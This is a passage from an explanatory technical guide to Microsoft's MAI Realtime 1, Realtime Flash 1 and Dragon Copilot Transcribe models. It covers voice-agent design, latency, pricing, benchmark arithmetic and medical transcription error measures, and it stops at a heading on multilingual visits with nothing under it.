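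1. Collect 200 typical photographs and write the edit for each one before seeing any results. Difficult jobs should be as common in the set as they are in the shop's real work.
2. Run every edit once on each model, at the setting the shop would actually pay for. Rerunning only the bad results would favour the less reliable model.
3. Remove the model names and shuffle which result appears on the left.
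4. Ask someone who knows the products to choose the better picture in each pair, with the original alongside, and to mark any picture the shop couldn't publish.
5. Count the wins. With 200 votes, a model needs about 114 wins before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Generating 200 pairs of images, with one image in each pair priced at $35 per 1,000 and the other at $175 per 1,000, would cost $42. One vote on each of 200 pairs is better than four votes on each of 50, because people looking at the same pair tend to agree, so extra votes on it add less information than votes on new pairs.

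The number of votes required rises quickly as the difference shrinks. It is roughly 2/*d*², where *d* is the difference between the better model's true share of wins and 50%, written as a decimal. For a 60% share, *d* is 0.1, so the test needs about 200 votes. With that many, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about a 5% chance of finding one when the models are equally good.

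| Elo gap | Better model's share of wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (2.7 over Sunburst at max) | 50.6% | about 60,000 |
| 24 (the preview's lead in scene and style) | 53.4% | about 1,700 |
| 65 (2.7 over 2.6) | 59.2% | about 230 |
| 147 | 70% | 50 |

Artificial Analysis also lets visitors see a ranking based only on their own votes. This took 30 votes when the site opened, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. Even if all of them compared the same two models, 30 votes would be too few to reliably detect a difference unless the better model won about three-quarters of the time.

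If 200 votes on the shop's own pictures produce no clear winner, any difference between the models is unlikely to matter to its customers. The shop can then choose on price, speed and the number of pictures marked as unusable.

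## Holding a spoken conversation with MAI Realtime 1

MAI Realtime 1 is Microsoft's first *speech-to-speech model*, which takes in speech and answers in speech. Microsoft offers it mainly for customer service, where a program has to understand a caller, look something up and reply before the silence becomes awkward. 钟 points out that Microsoft's earlier MAI voice models each turned either speech into text or text into speech. A company that wanted a *voice agent*, an AI agent that people talk to, had to combine several of them.

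### Two ways to build a voice agent

Suppose a customer phones the shop that sells the enamel kettles and asks, "Can you deliver my kettle on Friday instead?" A chain of models deals with the request in three steps:

1. A transcription model turns the customer's speech into text.
2. A text model works out what the customer wants, looks up the order with a software tool and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesis model reads the reply aloud.

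A speech-to-speech model does all three jobs. Such models usually cut the sound into short slices and convert each slice into numbers, much as a text model splits writing into tokens. The network predicts the numbers for the reply, and a decoder turns them into sound.

A chain gives the developer more control. The shop could pick any text model, replace the voice without changing the rest, and block a forbidden sentence before the customer hears it. But a transcript drops the tone of voice, so a cheerful "fine" and an angry one reach the text model as the same word. Any mistake in the transcript also affects the later steps.

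A single model can use the speaker's tone and avoids hand-offs between steps, but the developer has less to inspect when something goes wrong and depends on one supplier for languages and voices.

Many products mix the two designs. Microsoft's *Azure Speech Voice Live* describes a service that combines transcription, language and synthesis models, but developers can also use it to run OpenAI's speech-to-speech models. MAI Realtime 1 produces the spoken replies itself and uses a stronger reasoning engine for harder requests.

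### The first link in a chain

Microsoft's own option for the first step is MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which it released on 1 October for 60 languages. As a streaming model, it produces text while the person is still speaking. It outputs a first version a little more than a tenth of a second after the sound arrives, then revises it as more words come in before producing a final version.

Artificial Analysis tested it on about eight hours of recordings, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). Half the score came from AA-AgentTalk, the firm's set of speech meant for voice agents, and a quarter each from European Parliament speeches and companies' calls with investors. Microsoft's model ranked first of 38 for accuracy, with a word error rate of 2.5%, or about one wrong word in 40. The comparison below combines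 figures from Le Fil IA and 李.

| Model | Word error rate | Delay to final text | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s | $9 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s | – |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3 |
| Cartesia Ink Preview | 3.1% | 0.11 s | – |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.6% | 0.14 s | $6.50 |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 s | $4 |

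Microsoft's model is more accurate than Grok by one word in 500, which few callers would notice, though they might well notice the 0.36-second difference in speed. Meta's Muse is nearly as quick as Microsoft's model at a third of the price, and Microsoft's $9 introductory rate lasts only until the end of the year.

An error rate of 2.5% is low for a transcript, but errors matter more when an agent acts on every sentence. If errors fell at random, about 40% of 20-word requests would contain at least one. Real errors cluster in bad recordings and unusual names, so fewer requests are affected, but some of those contain many errors. A text model set up for a kettle shop can usually tell that "my cattle" means "my kettle". It can't work out a misheard digit in an order number, so a well-designed agent reads the number back.

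### One exchange, timed

The delays in the table below run from when the customer stops speaking to the first sound of the reply. Only the 0.13-second figure was measured. The others are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a real system could be faster or slower at each step.

| Step | Chain | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait to confirm that the customer has finished | 0.50 s | 0.50 s |
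| Final transcript | 0.13 s | – |
| First words from the text model | 0.40 s | – |
| First sound from speech synthesis | 0.15 s | – |
| First sound from the single model | – | 0.50 s |
| Telephone network, both directions | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| **Total** | **1.28 s** | **1.10 s** |

People in conversation typically leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds, so both totals would feel slow. The largest delay in the chain is the wait at the start. A simple agent can't tell a finished sentence from a pause for thought, so it waits for a fixed period of silence. With a shorter wait, the agent answers sooner but also interrupts people who speak slowly. A model that also uses wording and intonation to judge whether the speaker has finished can often wait less. With a wait of 0.2 seconds, the single model in this example would answer after 0.8 seconds.

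The gap between the two designs almost disappears when the agent has to look something up. If the shop's order system takes 0.6 seconds and the model then needs as long as before to start its reply, the chain takes 2.28 seconds and the single model 2.20. Either agent should say "Let me check that for you" to shorten the silence. The answer won't arrive any sooner, so a speed test should record both the time until the agent first speaks and the time until it starts to answer.

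Streaming lets some of these steps overlap. As 李 notes, an agent can start to reason and prepare its tools before the customer has finished the sentence. The shop's agent could fetch the order as soon as it has the words "my kettle", which would hide most or all of the 0.6 seconds. Acting early is safe for looking things up but not for changing them. If the customer says "on Friday, no, sorry, Saturday", an agent that acted at "Friday" would book the wrong day.

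### Listening while speaking

A *full-duplex* voice model keeps processing the caller's speech while it talks. 钟 describes the August test version of MAI Realtime as natively full duplex, meaning that the ability is part of the model and not of software around it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a full-duplex model that OpenAI opened to developers in September. Like MAI Realtime 1, that model passes deeper reasoning to other models.

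Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, shows one way this can work, though Microsoft's design may differ. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi takes in a slice of the caller's audio and produces a slice of its own, which can be speech or silence. This means no separate program has to decide whose turn it is.

An agent without this ability can still allow interruptions by using a small detector that stops the reply when it detects sound on the line. But people often make sounds without wanting the other speaker to stop, such as when they say "mm-hm", cough or answer someone else in the room.

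Suppose the shop's agent is saying, "Friday is free between nine and twelve, and there is a charge of five dollars for the change." After "twelve", the customer breaks in with "Actually, make it Saturday." A good agent, of either design, has to do the following:

1. Subtract its own voice from the incoming sound. On a speakerphone, the reply comes back through the customer's microphone, and the agent could otherwise interrupt itself.
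2. Judge whether the new sound is an interruption, an "mm-hm" or background noise.
3. Stop speaking and discard any sound that is ready but has not yet played. Models often generate speech faster than the telephone can play it.
4. Correct its record of the conversation, so that the record ends at "twelve". If it keeps the whole sentence, the model will proceed as though the customer knew about the five dollars.
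5. Cancel the Friday booking if it has already started, and check Saturday.

Developers easily overlook the fourth step because the conversation sounds normal without it. If they skip it, the customer first learns of the charge from the bill.

According to IT之家's *微软首款语音对语音模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Microsoft promises that MAI Realtime 1 can handle interruptions and brief acknowledgements, wait for people to finish, and follow a request in a noisy room or when several people talk at once. The report gives no figures for how often the model succeeds. Enterprise DNA (2026), a weaker source, adds that businesses could adjust how the August version responded to interruptions.

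The right setting depends on the callers. The agent will talk over people if it is too slow to stop, but a barking dog can silence it if it stops too readily. The shop could play the agent 50 recordings of real interruptions and 50 of coughs, acknowledgements and background noise, and count both kinds of mistake. Reducing one kind usually increases the other, so a test with only interruptions would favour a setting that makes the agent stop too readily.

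### What MAI Realtime 1 offers

The August test version had two voices, Victoria and Grant. 钟 lists 16 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Enterprise DNA reports 18, but 16 is more credible because 钟 names each language. Users could choose a language or let the model detect it, and could switch partway through a conversation. The model could not sing or make sound effects.

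IT之家 doesn't give the number of languages or list the voices for the November release, so the August numbers are only a guide. A business that needs Polish, for example, should test the model in Polish before planning around it. Even in a listed language, quality can vary a good deal with the accent and the telephone line.

Developers set the model's tone, style and behaviour through written instructions. They can connect it to a company's systems so it can make bookings or handle service requests during a call. The model accepts the same messages as OpenAI's Realtime API, which programs use to exchange live audio with OpenAI's voice models. A shop with an agent built on OpenAI's model can therefore try Microsoft's without rewriting the whole program, although the agent's instructions may need adjusting.

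The travel company Agoda and Reservations.ai have begun trials of the model. Microsoft plans to use it in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its call-centre software, and in Dragon Copilot, where it would play patients so that nurses can practise difficult conversations. Mistakes matter less in that training than in a real service call, because a simulated patient who misunderstands a question harms no one.

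The model's release stage remains unclear, so a company should ask Microsoft about it before putting real customers on the line.

### What a call costs

Microsoft charges $0.01 per minute of audio for MAI Realtime 1, according to IT之家. Reasoning costs a further $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

Suppose the call about the kettle lasts five minutes and needs reasoning four times. Each time, the engine receives 5,000 tokens (the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and the order record) and produces 300. The audio costs 5 cents, the reasoning input 2 cents and the reasoning output 0.6 cents, for a total of 7.6 cents. Long instructions raise the bill because the engine may receive them again at every step.

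A chain built from Microsoft's own parts costs more than MAI Realtime 1. Five minutes of streaming transcription costs 4.5 cents. If the agent speaks for half the call, at about 900 characters a minute, the synthesis model MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash adds 3.4 cents at $15 per million characters. That makes 7.9 cents before the cost of a text model, compared with 5 cents for MAI Realtime 1 before reasoning. Using Meta's cheaper transcription lowers the chain's total to 4.9 cents, which removes MAI Realtime 1's price advantage.

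In Microsoft's published figures for the Big Bench Audio benchmark, the model cost about $1.35 per hour of input audio, more than twice the $0.60 an hour costs at the base rate of a cent a minute. The spoken answers and the reasoning probably account for the difference. Measuring a few dozen complete calls would therefore give a better budget estimate than multiplying minutes by a cent.

### Microsoft's results for MAI Realtime 1

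Big Bench Audio is a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions that Artificial Analysis adapted from a written test. In some, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. In others, it counts objects or works out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. IT之家 gives these results from Microsoft:

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per hour of input audio |
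|---|---|---|
| MAI Realtime 1 | 98.9% | $1.35 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 97.2% | $4.80 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 High | 96.6% | $4.14 |

At those rates, Microsoft's model would get 11 of 1,000 questions wrong, Grok 28 and OpenAI's 34. The difference in cost is more impressive than that in accuracy, because all three models are near the top of the scale. The test shows that MAI Realtime 1 can reason about a clearly spoken question. It involves no interruptions, background noise or order system, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would handle the kettle call.

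Microsoft also claims that MAI Realtime 1 beats OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 on quality, speed and price, in public benchmarks and Microsoft's own product tests. The Big Bench Audio figures above are for the older GPT-Realtime-2, so they don't directly support that claim.

On a second benchmark, Tau-Voice, Microsoft places the model on the "performance–price frontier", meaning that no other model in the comparison was both better and cheaper. The cheapest model is always on this frontier, even if it scores badly. IT之家 gives no Tau-Voice score for MAI Realtime 1.

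### Microsoft Realtime Flash 1

The day after the MAI launch, Microsoft announced another speech-to-speech model with a very similar name, Microsoft Realtime Flash 1. *Voice agents in Microsoft Foundry Agent Service now generally available* (Microsoft, 2026) introduces it as a low-cost model for customer support, appointments and routine requests, meant for companies that expect millions of calls a day.

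| | MAI Realtime 1 | Microsoft Realtime Flash 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 17 November | 18 November |
| Price | $0.01 per audio minute, plus reasoning | The "Lite" rate of Microsoft's Voice Live service |
| Release stage | Open to developers, stage unclear | Preview |
| Main published score | 98.9% on Big Bench Audio | 70.9 on τ³-Voice |

Microsoft compares Flash 1 only with OpenAI's models and does not mention MAI Realtime 1 when describing it, although the name suggests that Flash 1 is the small version of MAI Realtime 1. Like Decision 1.1, Flash 1 also lacks the MAI prefix.

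It is therefore unknown whether the two voice models share a base model. Neither model's results are evidence about the other until Microsoft explains the connection.

### How τ³-Voice works

Microsoft's test of Flash 1 is closer to the kettle call than Big Bench Audio is. τ³-Voice (τ is the Greek letter tau) belongs to a series of benchmarks from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It extends an earlier text-based test to speech, and each task is a complete simulated call:

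1. The agent receives a company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its records.
2. A language model with a synthetic voice plays the customer. It has a goal, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight, and some facts that it reveals only during the conversation.
3. The two talk until the call ends. The simulated customer can interrupt, and the test can add accents and background noise.
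4. A program compares the company's records with the state they should be in after a correct call.

The last step makes the test strict. An agent fails the task if it books the wrong flight, however friendly it sounds, or if it grants a refund the rules don't allow, even though the customer would be pleased.

The tasks come from retail, airlines and telecoms. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to take steps such as switching off flight mode on a phone. The agent can't take these steps itself, so it has to give instructions the customer can follow and then find out whether they worked.

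### Where the 7.2-point lead comes from

In Microsoft's internal test, Flash 1 averaged 70.9 and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 averaged 63.7, a lead of 7.2 points. Flash 1 was 16.6 points ahead in telecoms and 3.5 ahead in retail, but 6.0 behind in airline tasks. The unweighted average of those three differences is 4.7 points, which is smaller than the 7.2-point lead.

The number of tasks very probably explains the discrepancy. The standard task sets contain 114 telecom tasks, 114 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. If every task counts equally, the airline result has less than half the weight of either of the others:

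(114 × 16.6 + 114 × 3.5 − 50 × 6.0) / 278 = 7.16

That rounds to Microsoft's 7.2. The averages also match whole numbers of tasks, since 197 successes out of 278 make 70.9% and 177 make 63.7%. Microsoft reports that Flash 1 beat the smaller GPT-Realtime-2.1-Mini by 39.2 points, which puts Mini at 31.7%, or 88 successes. All three scores are consistent with each model attempting each task once.

On that assumption, the differences between Flash 1 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 look like this:

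| Type of task | Difference in points | Tasks | Difference in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | +16.6 | 114 | +19 |
| Retail | +3.5 | 114 | +4 |
| Airline | −6.0 | 50 | −3 |
| All | +7.2 | 278 | +20 |

Nearly all of the lead comes from telecoms. In the other 164 tasks, Flash 1 completed just one more than OpenAI's model.

A voice model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so small differences can easily arise by chance. With one attempt per task, a cautious margin of error is about 13 points for telecoms or retail and 20 for airlines. Only the telecom lead is larger than its margin. The overall lead is 7.2 points, with a margin of about 8, or somewhat less because both models faced the same tasks. Flash 1 is therefore probably better at the telecom tasks, but the results are too uncertain to tell which model is better at the retail or airline tasks.

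Weighting every task equally is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes each subject count in proportion to the number of tasks Sierra wrote for it. A company should weight the results by the mix of calls it receives. An airline would look only at the airline tasks, and those 50 are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Flash 1 failed 81 of the 278 simulated calls, or 29%. A real service would probably fail less often, because the simulated tasks are harder than a typical question about opening hours. But a company that handles a million calls a day would still need a reliable way to notice failures and pass those callers to a person.

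### Putting an agent on the telephone

To answer a company's phone calls, a speech-to-speech model needs a connection to the phone network, access to the company's records, and rules about what it may do. Foundry's voice agents, which Microsoft first previewed in March, supply these. Liao (2026), in *Public preview*, presented the March preview as a way to combine live speech with Foundry's existing tools for building agents.

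The shop would set up its agent in roughly this order:

1. **Choose a model.** The options include OpenAI's GPT Realtime models, its full-duplex GPT Live 1 and Microsoft Realtime Flash 1. Microsoft's list of new speech-to-speech options for voice agents does not include MAI Realtime 1, so a developer who wants that model should check whether the toolkit supports it.
2. **Connect the company's information.** Foundry IQ, Microsoft's service for searching company documents, can supply the delivery rules and product details.
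3. **Add tools.** The agent can call tools on a server through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to software), or ask the shop's own application to run a function, such as looking up an order.
4. **Set limits.** Microsoft provides guardrails, which are checks on what the agent may say and do. The shop could also let the agent change a delivery date but not issue a refund.
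5. **Connect the calls.** The agent can work on a website or through telephone and call-centre systems such as Teams Phone, Twilio and Genesys, so the shop can keep its number.

GPT Live 1 can also pass a task to another agent in Foundry while the conversation continues. The shop might use one agent for deliveries and another for repairs, but the customer would hear only the voice model.

Important limits should be built into the tools as well as the written instructions. A persistent caller may talk the model into a refund above $50 even if the instructions forbid it, so the refund tool should reject any amount above $50.

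### Finding the cause of a slow answer

Foundry records a *trace* of each turn, a log of the steps between the customer's words and the agent's reply. In Microsoft's example, the agent is slow to answer a question about a bill, and the trace shows whether the delay came from speech recognition, the model, the billing system or speech synthesis.

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop waits 5.9 seconds for an answer, and the trace contains these times:

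| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the sentence | 0.5 s |
| Speech recognition | 0.1 s |
| Text model decides to look up the order | 0.4 s |
| Order system responds | 4.3 s |
| Text model starts its reply | 0.4 s |
| Speech synthesis | 0.2 s |

A faster voice model would barely help this customer, because the order system takes up nearly three-quarters of the time. The shop should first compare this lookup's time with the average and P95 for the same step in other calls, to see whether the lookup is always slow or was slow only this time. The fix might be a faster database query or an agent that starts the lookup earlier.

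If every step in the trace is quick but customers still complain about delays, the cause is probably outside the trace. A poor mobile connection can delay the sound on its way to Foundry and again on the way back. A simple way to check is to call the agent from a landline and a mobile phone at the same hour.

A speech-to-speech model recognizes speech, generates a reply and synthesizes audio in one step, so the trace shows how long the model and the tools each took, but not how long each part of the model's work took. Developers can still try shorter instructions, less reasoning or a different model, and see which change shortens the delay.

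### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A wrong answer takes more work, because every step may have finished on time and without an error message. The best method is to follow the call from the beginning and stop at the first mistake. Suppose a customer asks for the 15th and the shop delivers on the 16th:

1. Play the recording. If the customer said "sixteenth", the agent did as it was asked.
2. Compare the recording with the transcript. If the customer said "fifteenth" and the transcript has "sixteenth", the transcription model made the mistake.
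3. Check what the agent sent to the delivery system. If the transcript is right but the agent sent the 16th, the text model is at fault.
4. Check what the system sent back. It may have moved the delivery because the 15th was full, in which case the agent should have told the customer.
5. Listen to the reply. If the text has the right date and the voice read it wrongly, the cause is speech synthesis.

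For a speech-to-speech model, the second step can be misleading. The transcript in the log often comes from a separate model that runs alongside the voice model, so either one can get the words wrong when the other gets them right. The date the agent sent to the delivery system is better evidence. If the recording has the 15th and the agent sent the 16th, the voice model made the mistake, though the log won't show whether it misrecognized the date or changed it later.

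The shop can replay a conversation only if it has turned on audio and transcript capture. Many places require callers' consent for recording, and the files may contain addresses or payment details, so the shop should decide early who can open them and when to delete them. Without recordings, it could still have the agent repeat the date and wait for a "yes" before changing anything. That adds a few seconds to each call and catches many of these mistakes while the customer is still on the line.

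## Transcribing a medical visit with Dragon Copilot Transcribe

Dragon Copilot Transcribe transcribes the conversation during a medical visit. Other AI models in Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, use the transcript to draft the note that a doctor would otherwise type, so a mistake in the transcript can end up in a medical record. A delay of a few seconds does no harm because, unlike MAI Realtime 1, the model doesn't reply to the people speaking.

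### From dictation to recorded visits

The "Dragon" name comes from Nuance Communications, a speech recognition company that Microsoft bought for nearly $20 billion in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS25*. One older product, Dragon Medical One, types what the doctor dictates word for word. Another, DAX Copilot, records the visit and drafts a note from the conversation. Companies in this business call that *ambient* documentation because the doctor talks to the patient rather than the computer.

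In March 2025, Microsoft combined the two products under the name Dragon Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). It added a version for nurses that October (Microsoft, 2025). *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company was testing the nursing version outside general medical and surgical units in November 2026.

A medical visit is harder for a speech model to transcribe than dictation. In dictation, one person speaks clearly into a microphone and can correct a wrong word as soon as it appears on the screen. In a visit, people interrupt each other, turn away from the microphone and leave sentences unfinished, and the doctor is looking at the patient instead of the screen.

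### One visit, step by step

Suppose a 62-year-old man comes in with his wife to have his blood pressure checked. He takes amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, and his ankles have started to swell. The doctor lowers his dose from 10 milligrams to 5. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper*, which predates the new model, describes most of what happens to that conversation:

1. The doctor asks for consent to record. Microsoft leaves the exact procedure to the hospital or practice.
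2. Dragon Copilot records the visit. It supports up to 75 minutes of recording.
3. The software separates the speakers, so that it can tell the doctor's words from other people's.
4. Dragon Copilot Transcribe produces the transcript. This is the new model's step, and it may do the third step as well, because Microsoft's current transcription models can label speakers.
5. A different AI model drafts the note. Microsoft chooses that model according to the doctor's main specialty, so a cardiologist and a dermatologist could get different notes from the same transcript.
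6. The doctor checks the draft against the visit, corrects it and takes responsibility for it.
7. The approved note goes into the patient's electronic record. Microsoft says that Dragon Copilot can put each part into the right field, and that it also picks up more than 12 types of order, such as a request for a test. In Manchester, 150 clinicians tried the product in a pilot, and one of the people involved told Microsoft that it filled in the record without any copying and pasting.

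The model that writes the note works from text, so if the doctor says "five milligrams" and the transcript has "nine", the note will contain the wrong dose. The whitepaper describes a language model that may use only data from the current note, not outside sources or earlier sessions, so it could not check a misheard dose against a previous prescription.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. MAI-Transcribe-2, Microsoft's general transcription model from September, processes an hour of audio in about 10 seconds. At that rate, a 20-minute visit would take three to four seconds.

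### Is it a medical model?

The most specific account of Dragon Copilot Transcribe is a single paragraph in DoNews' *微软发布自研医疗语音模型MAI-Transcribe-2* (2026), a Chinese news item labeled as AI-generated. It reports that the product now runs on MAI-Transcribe-2, which transcribes all of the product's conversations between doctors and patients. The item doesn't mention dictation, which needs text to appear while the doctor is still speaking.

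The summary is machine-written and therefore weak evidence, but Microsoft's earlier statements make it believable. In July, Microsoft AI reported that the previous version, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, had taken over Dragon Copilot's multilingual work. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) listed clinical note-taking among the new version's uses. Using MAI models for all recordings instead of some would be the obvious next step.

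It is less clear whether Microsoft trained the model further on medical speech. Dragon Copilot Transcribe could be the general model with a list of drug names attached, or a post-trained version with the same name. The model card recommends word lists for medications and procedures and doesn't mention medical training.

Other evidence suggests that Dragon Copilot used a special version of the model. In July, Microsoft AI cited its work with Dragon Copilot as an example of adapting models together with specialists. It also said that MAI-Transcribe-1.5 covered 58 languages in Dragon Copilot. Seven weeks earlier, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) had given 43 for the public model. Either the public model gained 15 languages in that time or Dragon Copilot had its own variant.

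Microsoft certainly has suitable recordings for further training on medical speech. An older Microsoft brochure says Dragon Copilot's technology was trained on more than a billion minutes of medical dictation a year and more than 20 million recorded visits, though this describes the models that MAI has been replacing. The whitepaper lists refining general speech recognition technology among the uses of Dragon Copilot data, so further training is plausible. A hospital should ask about it before signing, because such training could reduce errors and the recordings would come from patients.

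### How many visits it handles

DoNews puts the volume at about 10 million visits a month, which fits the growth Microsoft has reported since Dragon Copilot's launch. At launch, *A Deeper Look at Microsoft Dragon Copilot* (K-Harper, 2025) gave a figure of 3 million for the previous month. The next two figures come from Microsoft's calls with investors, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems increase use of Microsoft ambient AI* and *Microsoft’s AI scribe tops 17M patient encounters*. The July 2026 figure comes from Microsoft AI.

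| Reported | Visits | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3 million in a month | 3 million |
| July 2025 | 13 million in a quarter | 4.3 million |
| October 2025 | 17 million in a quarter | 5.7 million |
| July 2026 | 28 million in a quarter | 9.3 million |
| November 2026 | 10 million a month | 10 million |

DoNews also reports that the model reaches about a third of US physicians, which is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's numbers. The United States has roughly a million physicians, so a third would be more than 300,000. In July, Microsoft AI counted 170,000 medical providers using Dragon Copilot, which may include nurses and people in other countries. Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026) reported more than 100,000 clinicians in March, so use is growing quickly, but it would have had to almost double again in four months to reach 300,000.

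The claim may include more physicians than those whose visits the new model transcribes. Microsoft says more than 650,000 providers worldwide have used Dragon Medical One for dictation, and a third of US physicians could well be among them. The claim could also include every physician at a hospital that has bought the product.

Even the 170,000 don't all use it for every patient. The 28 million visits average about 165 each per quarter, or between two and three per working day, while many doctors see around 20 patients a day.

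The volume also makes a cheap model important to Microsoft. Outside developers pay $0.10 per hour of audio for MAI-Transcribe-2, an introductory price that lasts until the end of the year. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* (2026) lists the two previous versions at $0.36. If the average visit lasts 20 minutes, 10 million visits would cost about $330,000 a month at the new rate and $1.2 million at the old one. The difference is only a rough guide to the scale of Microsoft's savings, because its own costs are not the same as its prices and hospitals pay for Dragon Copilot as a whole.

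### Word error rate

Developers usually measure a transcription model by its *word error rate*. A person first writes out exactly what the speakers said, and a program then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this reference into the model's transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose the patient says, "I stopped the tablets because they made me dizzy", and the transcript reads, "I stopped tablets because they they made me busy." The model has deleted "the", inserted a second "they" and substituted "busy" for "dizzy". Three errors in nine spoken words give a rate of 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words.

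Word error rate weights every error equally. For example, two transcripts of a 200-word stretch of the visit could have ten errors each, giving both a word error rate of 5%. The first leaves out "um" ten times and would lead to the same note as a perfect transcript. The second leaves out "um" nine times and reverses the diagnosis by putting "hypotension" (low blood pressure) where the doctor said "hypertension" (high blood pressure).

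The omitted "um" may not be a mistake, because MAI-Transcribe-2 has a "verbatim" style that keeps fillers and false starts and a "clean" style that removes them. If the reference contains 12 fillers in 200 words, a flawless clean transcript would have a 6% error rate, higher than the transcript with the wrong diagnosis. A fair test has to use a reference in the same style as the output, or ignore fillers.

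### Counting errors in medical terms

One way to distinguish the two transcripts is to count errors only in the words that matter to the patient's care. Suppose the same 200 words include eight medical terms. The transcript that only drops fillers has a medical-term error rate of 0%, while the one with "hypotension" has one of the eight terms wrong, a rate of 12.5%.

This measure needs a second number to account for terms that nobody spoke. If the transcript adds "diabetes" when nobody said it, the model has still recognised seven of the eight spoken terms, so the first number doesn't change. But only seven of the nine medical terms now in the transcript are right.

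The choice of terms can also hide serious mistakes. "No chest pain" and "chest pain" contain the same medical term, and a list of drug names doesn't cover the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" milligrams. A useful list would include doses, negations and the words "left" and "right", along with diagnoses and medicines. Two companies that use different lists can't compare their results. One advantage of word error rate, though it is cruder, is that it doesn't depend on a list.

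Microsoft's whitepaper lists word error rate as its measure of speech recognition in Dragon Copilot but gives no values. Microsoft rates the text its language models generate on a scale from 1 to 5, with lower scores for problems that affect patient care more. A hospital would learn more from transcripts scored in a similar way than from the word error rate.

### Why 5.2% is not a clinical result

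In an item about medical visits, DoNews gives the model's word error rate as "only 5.2%". Microsoft AI's September launch post, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), gives the same figure as the general model's average over 60 languages on FLEURS, a public benchmark that Google researchers released in 2022.

FLEURS consists of recordings of native speakers reading single sentences aloud. The sentences come from general articles on subjects such as news and travel, and translators put them into each language. The readers finish each sentence and have nobody to interrupt. The recordings contain no doctors questioning patients and few of the drug names that make a medical visit hard to transcribe.

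The average across languages makes the number still less useful to any one clinic. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*, the product page, gives 3.4% for the top 25 languages. If those 25 are among the 60 and each language counts equally, the average for the other 35 is about 6.5%:

(60 × 5.2 − 25 × 3.4) / 35 = 6.5

So 5.2% probably overstates the error rate for English read aloud clearly and could greatly understate it for a noisy visit in a less common language. A hospital can't work out its own error rate from this figure.

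The product page also reports a 2% error rate in English from Artificial Analysis, where the model ranks second. Artificial Analysis's recordings are closer to everyday speech than those in FLEURS, and an outside test is better evidence than Microsoft's own, but these recordings aren't of medical visits either.

Microsoft AI has published one comparison from its work with Dragon Copilot, for the older MAI-Transcribe-1.5. In an internal test on multilingual recordings, it made 50% fewer transcription errors in most languages than the model it replaced, and half as many mistakes in identifying the language.

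These are relative figures. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% is a 50% reduction, and so is cutting it from 4% to 2%, but the first leaves a doctor far more to correct. Microsoft AI doesn't give the error rates themselves, the number of recordings or the languages in which the model did worse. It also doesn't say whether the recordings came from real visits. It says early research shows "promising improvements" in the notes written from the transcripts, but gives no number.

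According to the whitepaper, Microsoft puts a new model into Dragon Copilot only after an A/B test, in which the new and existing models each handle part of the work. If it followed that rule in November, it has directly compared MAI-Transcribe-2 with the previous model on the product's own recordings. Those results would be much more useful to a hospital than the FLEURS score.

### Who said it, and when

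A transcript can have every word right, and so a word error rate of zero, but still mislead by assigning words to the wrong speaker. For example, a doctor might try to put a patient at ease by saying, "My father had a heart attack at fifty." If the transcript assigns that sentence to the patient, the note may record a family history of early heart disease that he doesn't have.

MAI-Transcribe-2 labels speakers by comparing voices within a recording, a process called *diarization*. It gives each phrase a speaker number, such as 0 or 1, rather than a name or role, so Dragon Copilot still has to identify which number belongs to the doctor.

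The whitepaper says Dragon Copilot identifies the clinician as the main speaker and groups everyone else together, which is a tighter limit than the general model's. In the blood pressure visit, the patient says he takes his tablets every day, and his wife says, "Only when he remembers." Under a single label, the patient appears to contradict himself, and the model that writes the note has to infer from the wording that two people spoke. The same problem arises when parents answer for a child or carers answer for an elderly patient. Microsoft now advertises recording "multi-party" conversations, so it may have relaxed this limit in the new model.

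Time stamps make such mistakes easier to find. MAI-Transcribe-2 can record when each word begins and how long it lasts, so software can link a line in the transcript to the matching moment in the recording. A doctor who is unsure about a "5 mg" in the note could replay two seconds of audio instead of searching through 20 minutes. This only works if the hospital still has the recording.

The model's output also has a confidence field, which could help flag doubtful words. In the model card's sample, it is 0 for all four phrases, even the ones that look clear. A developer should check whether the field ever contains a useful value before building a warning on it.

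### Visits in more than one language

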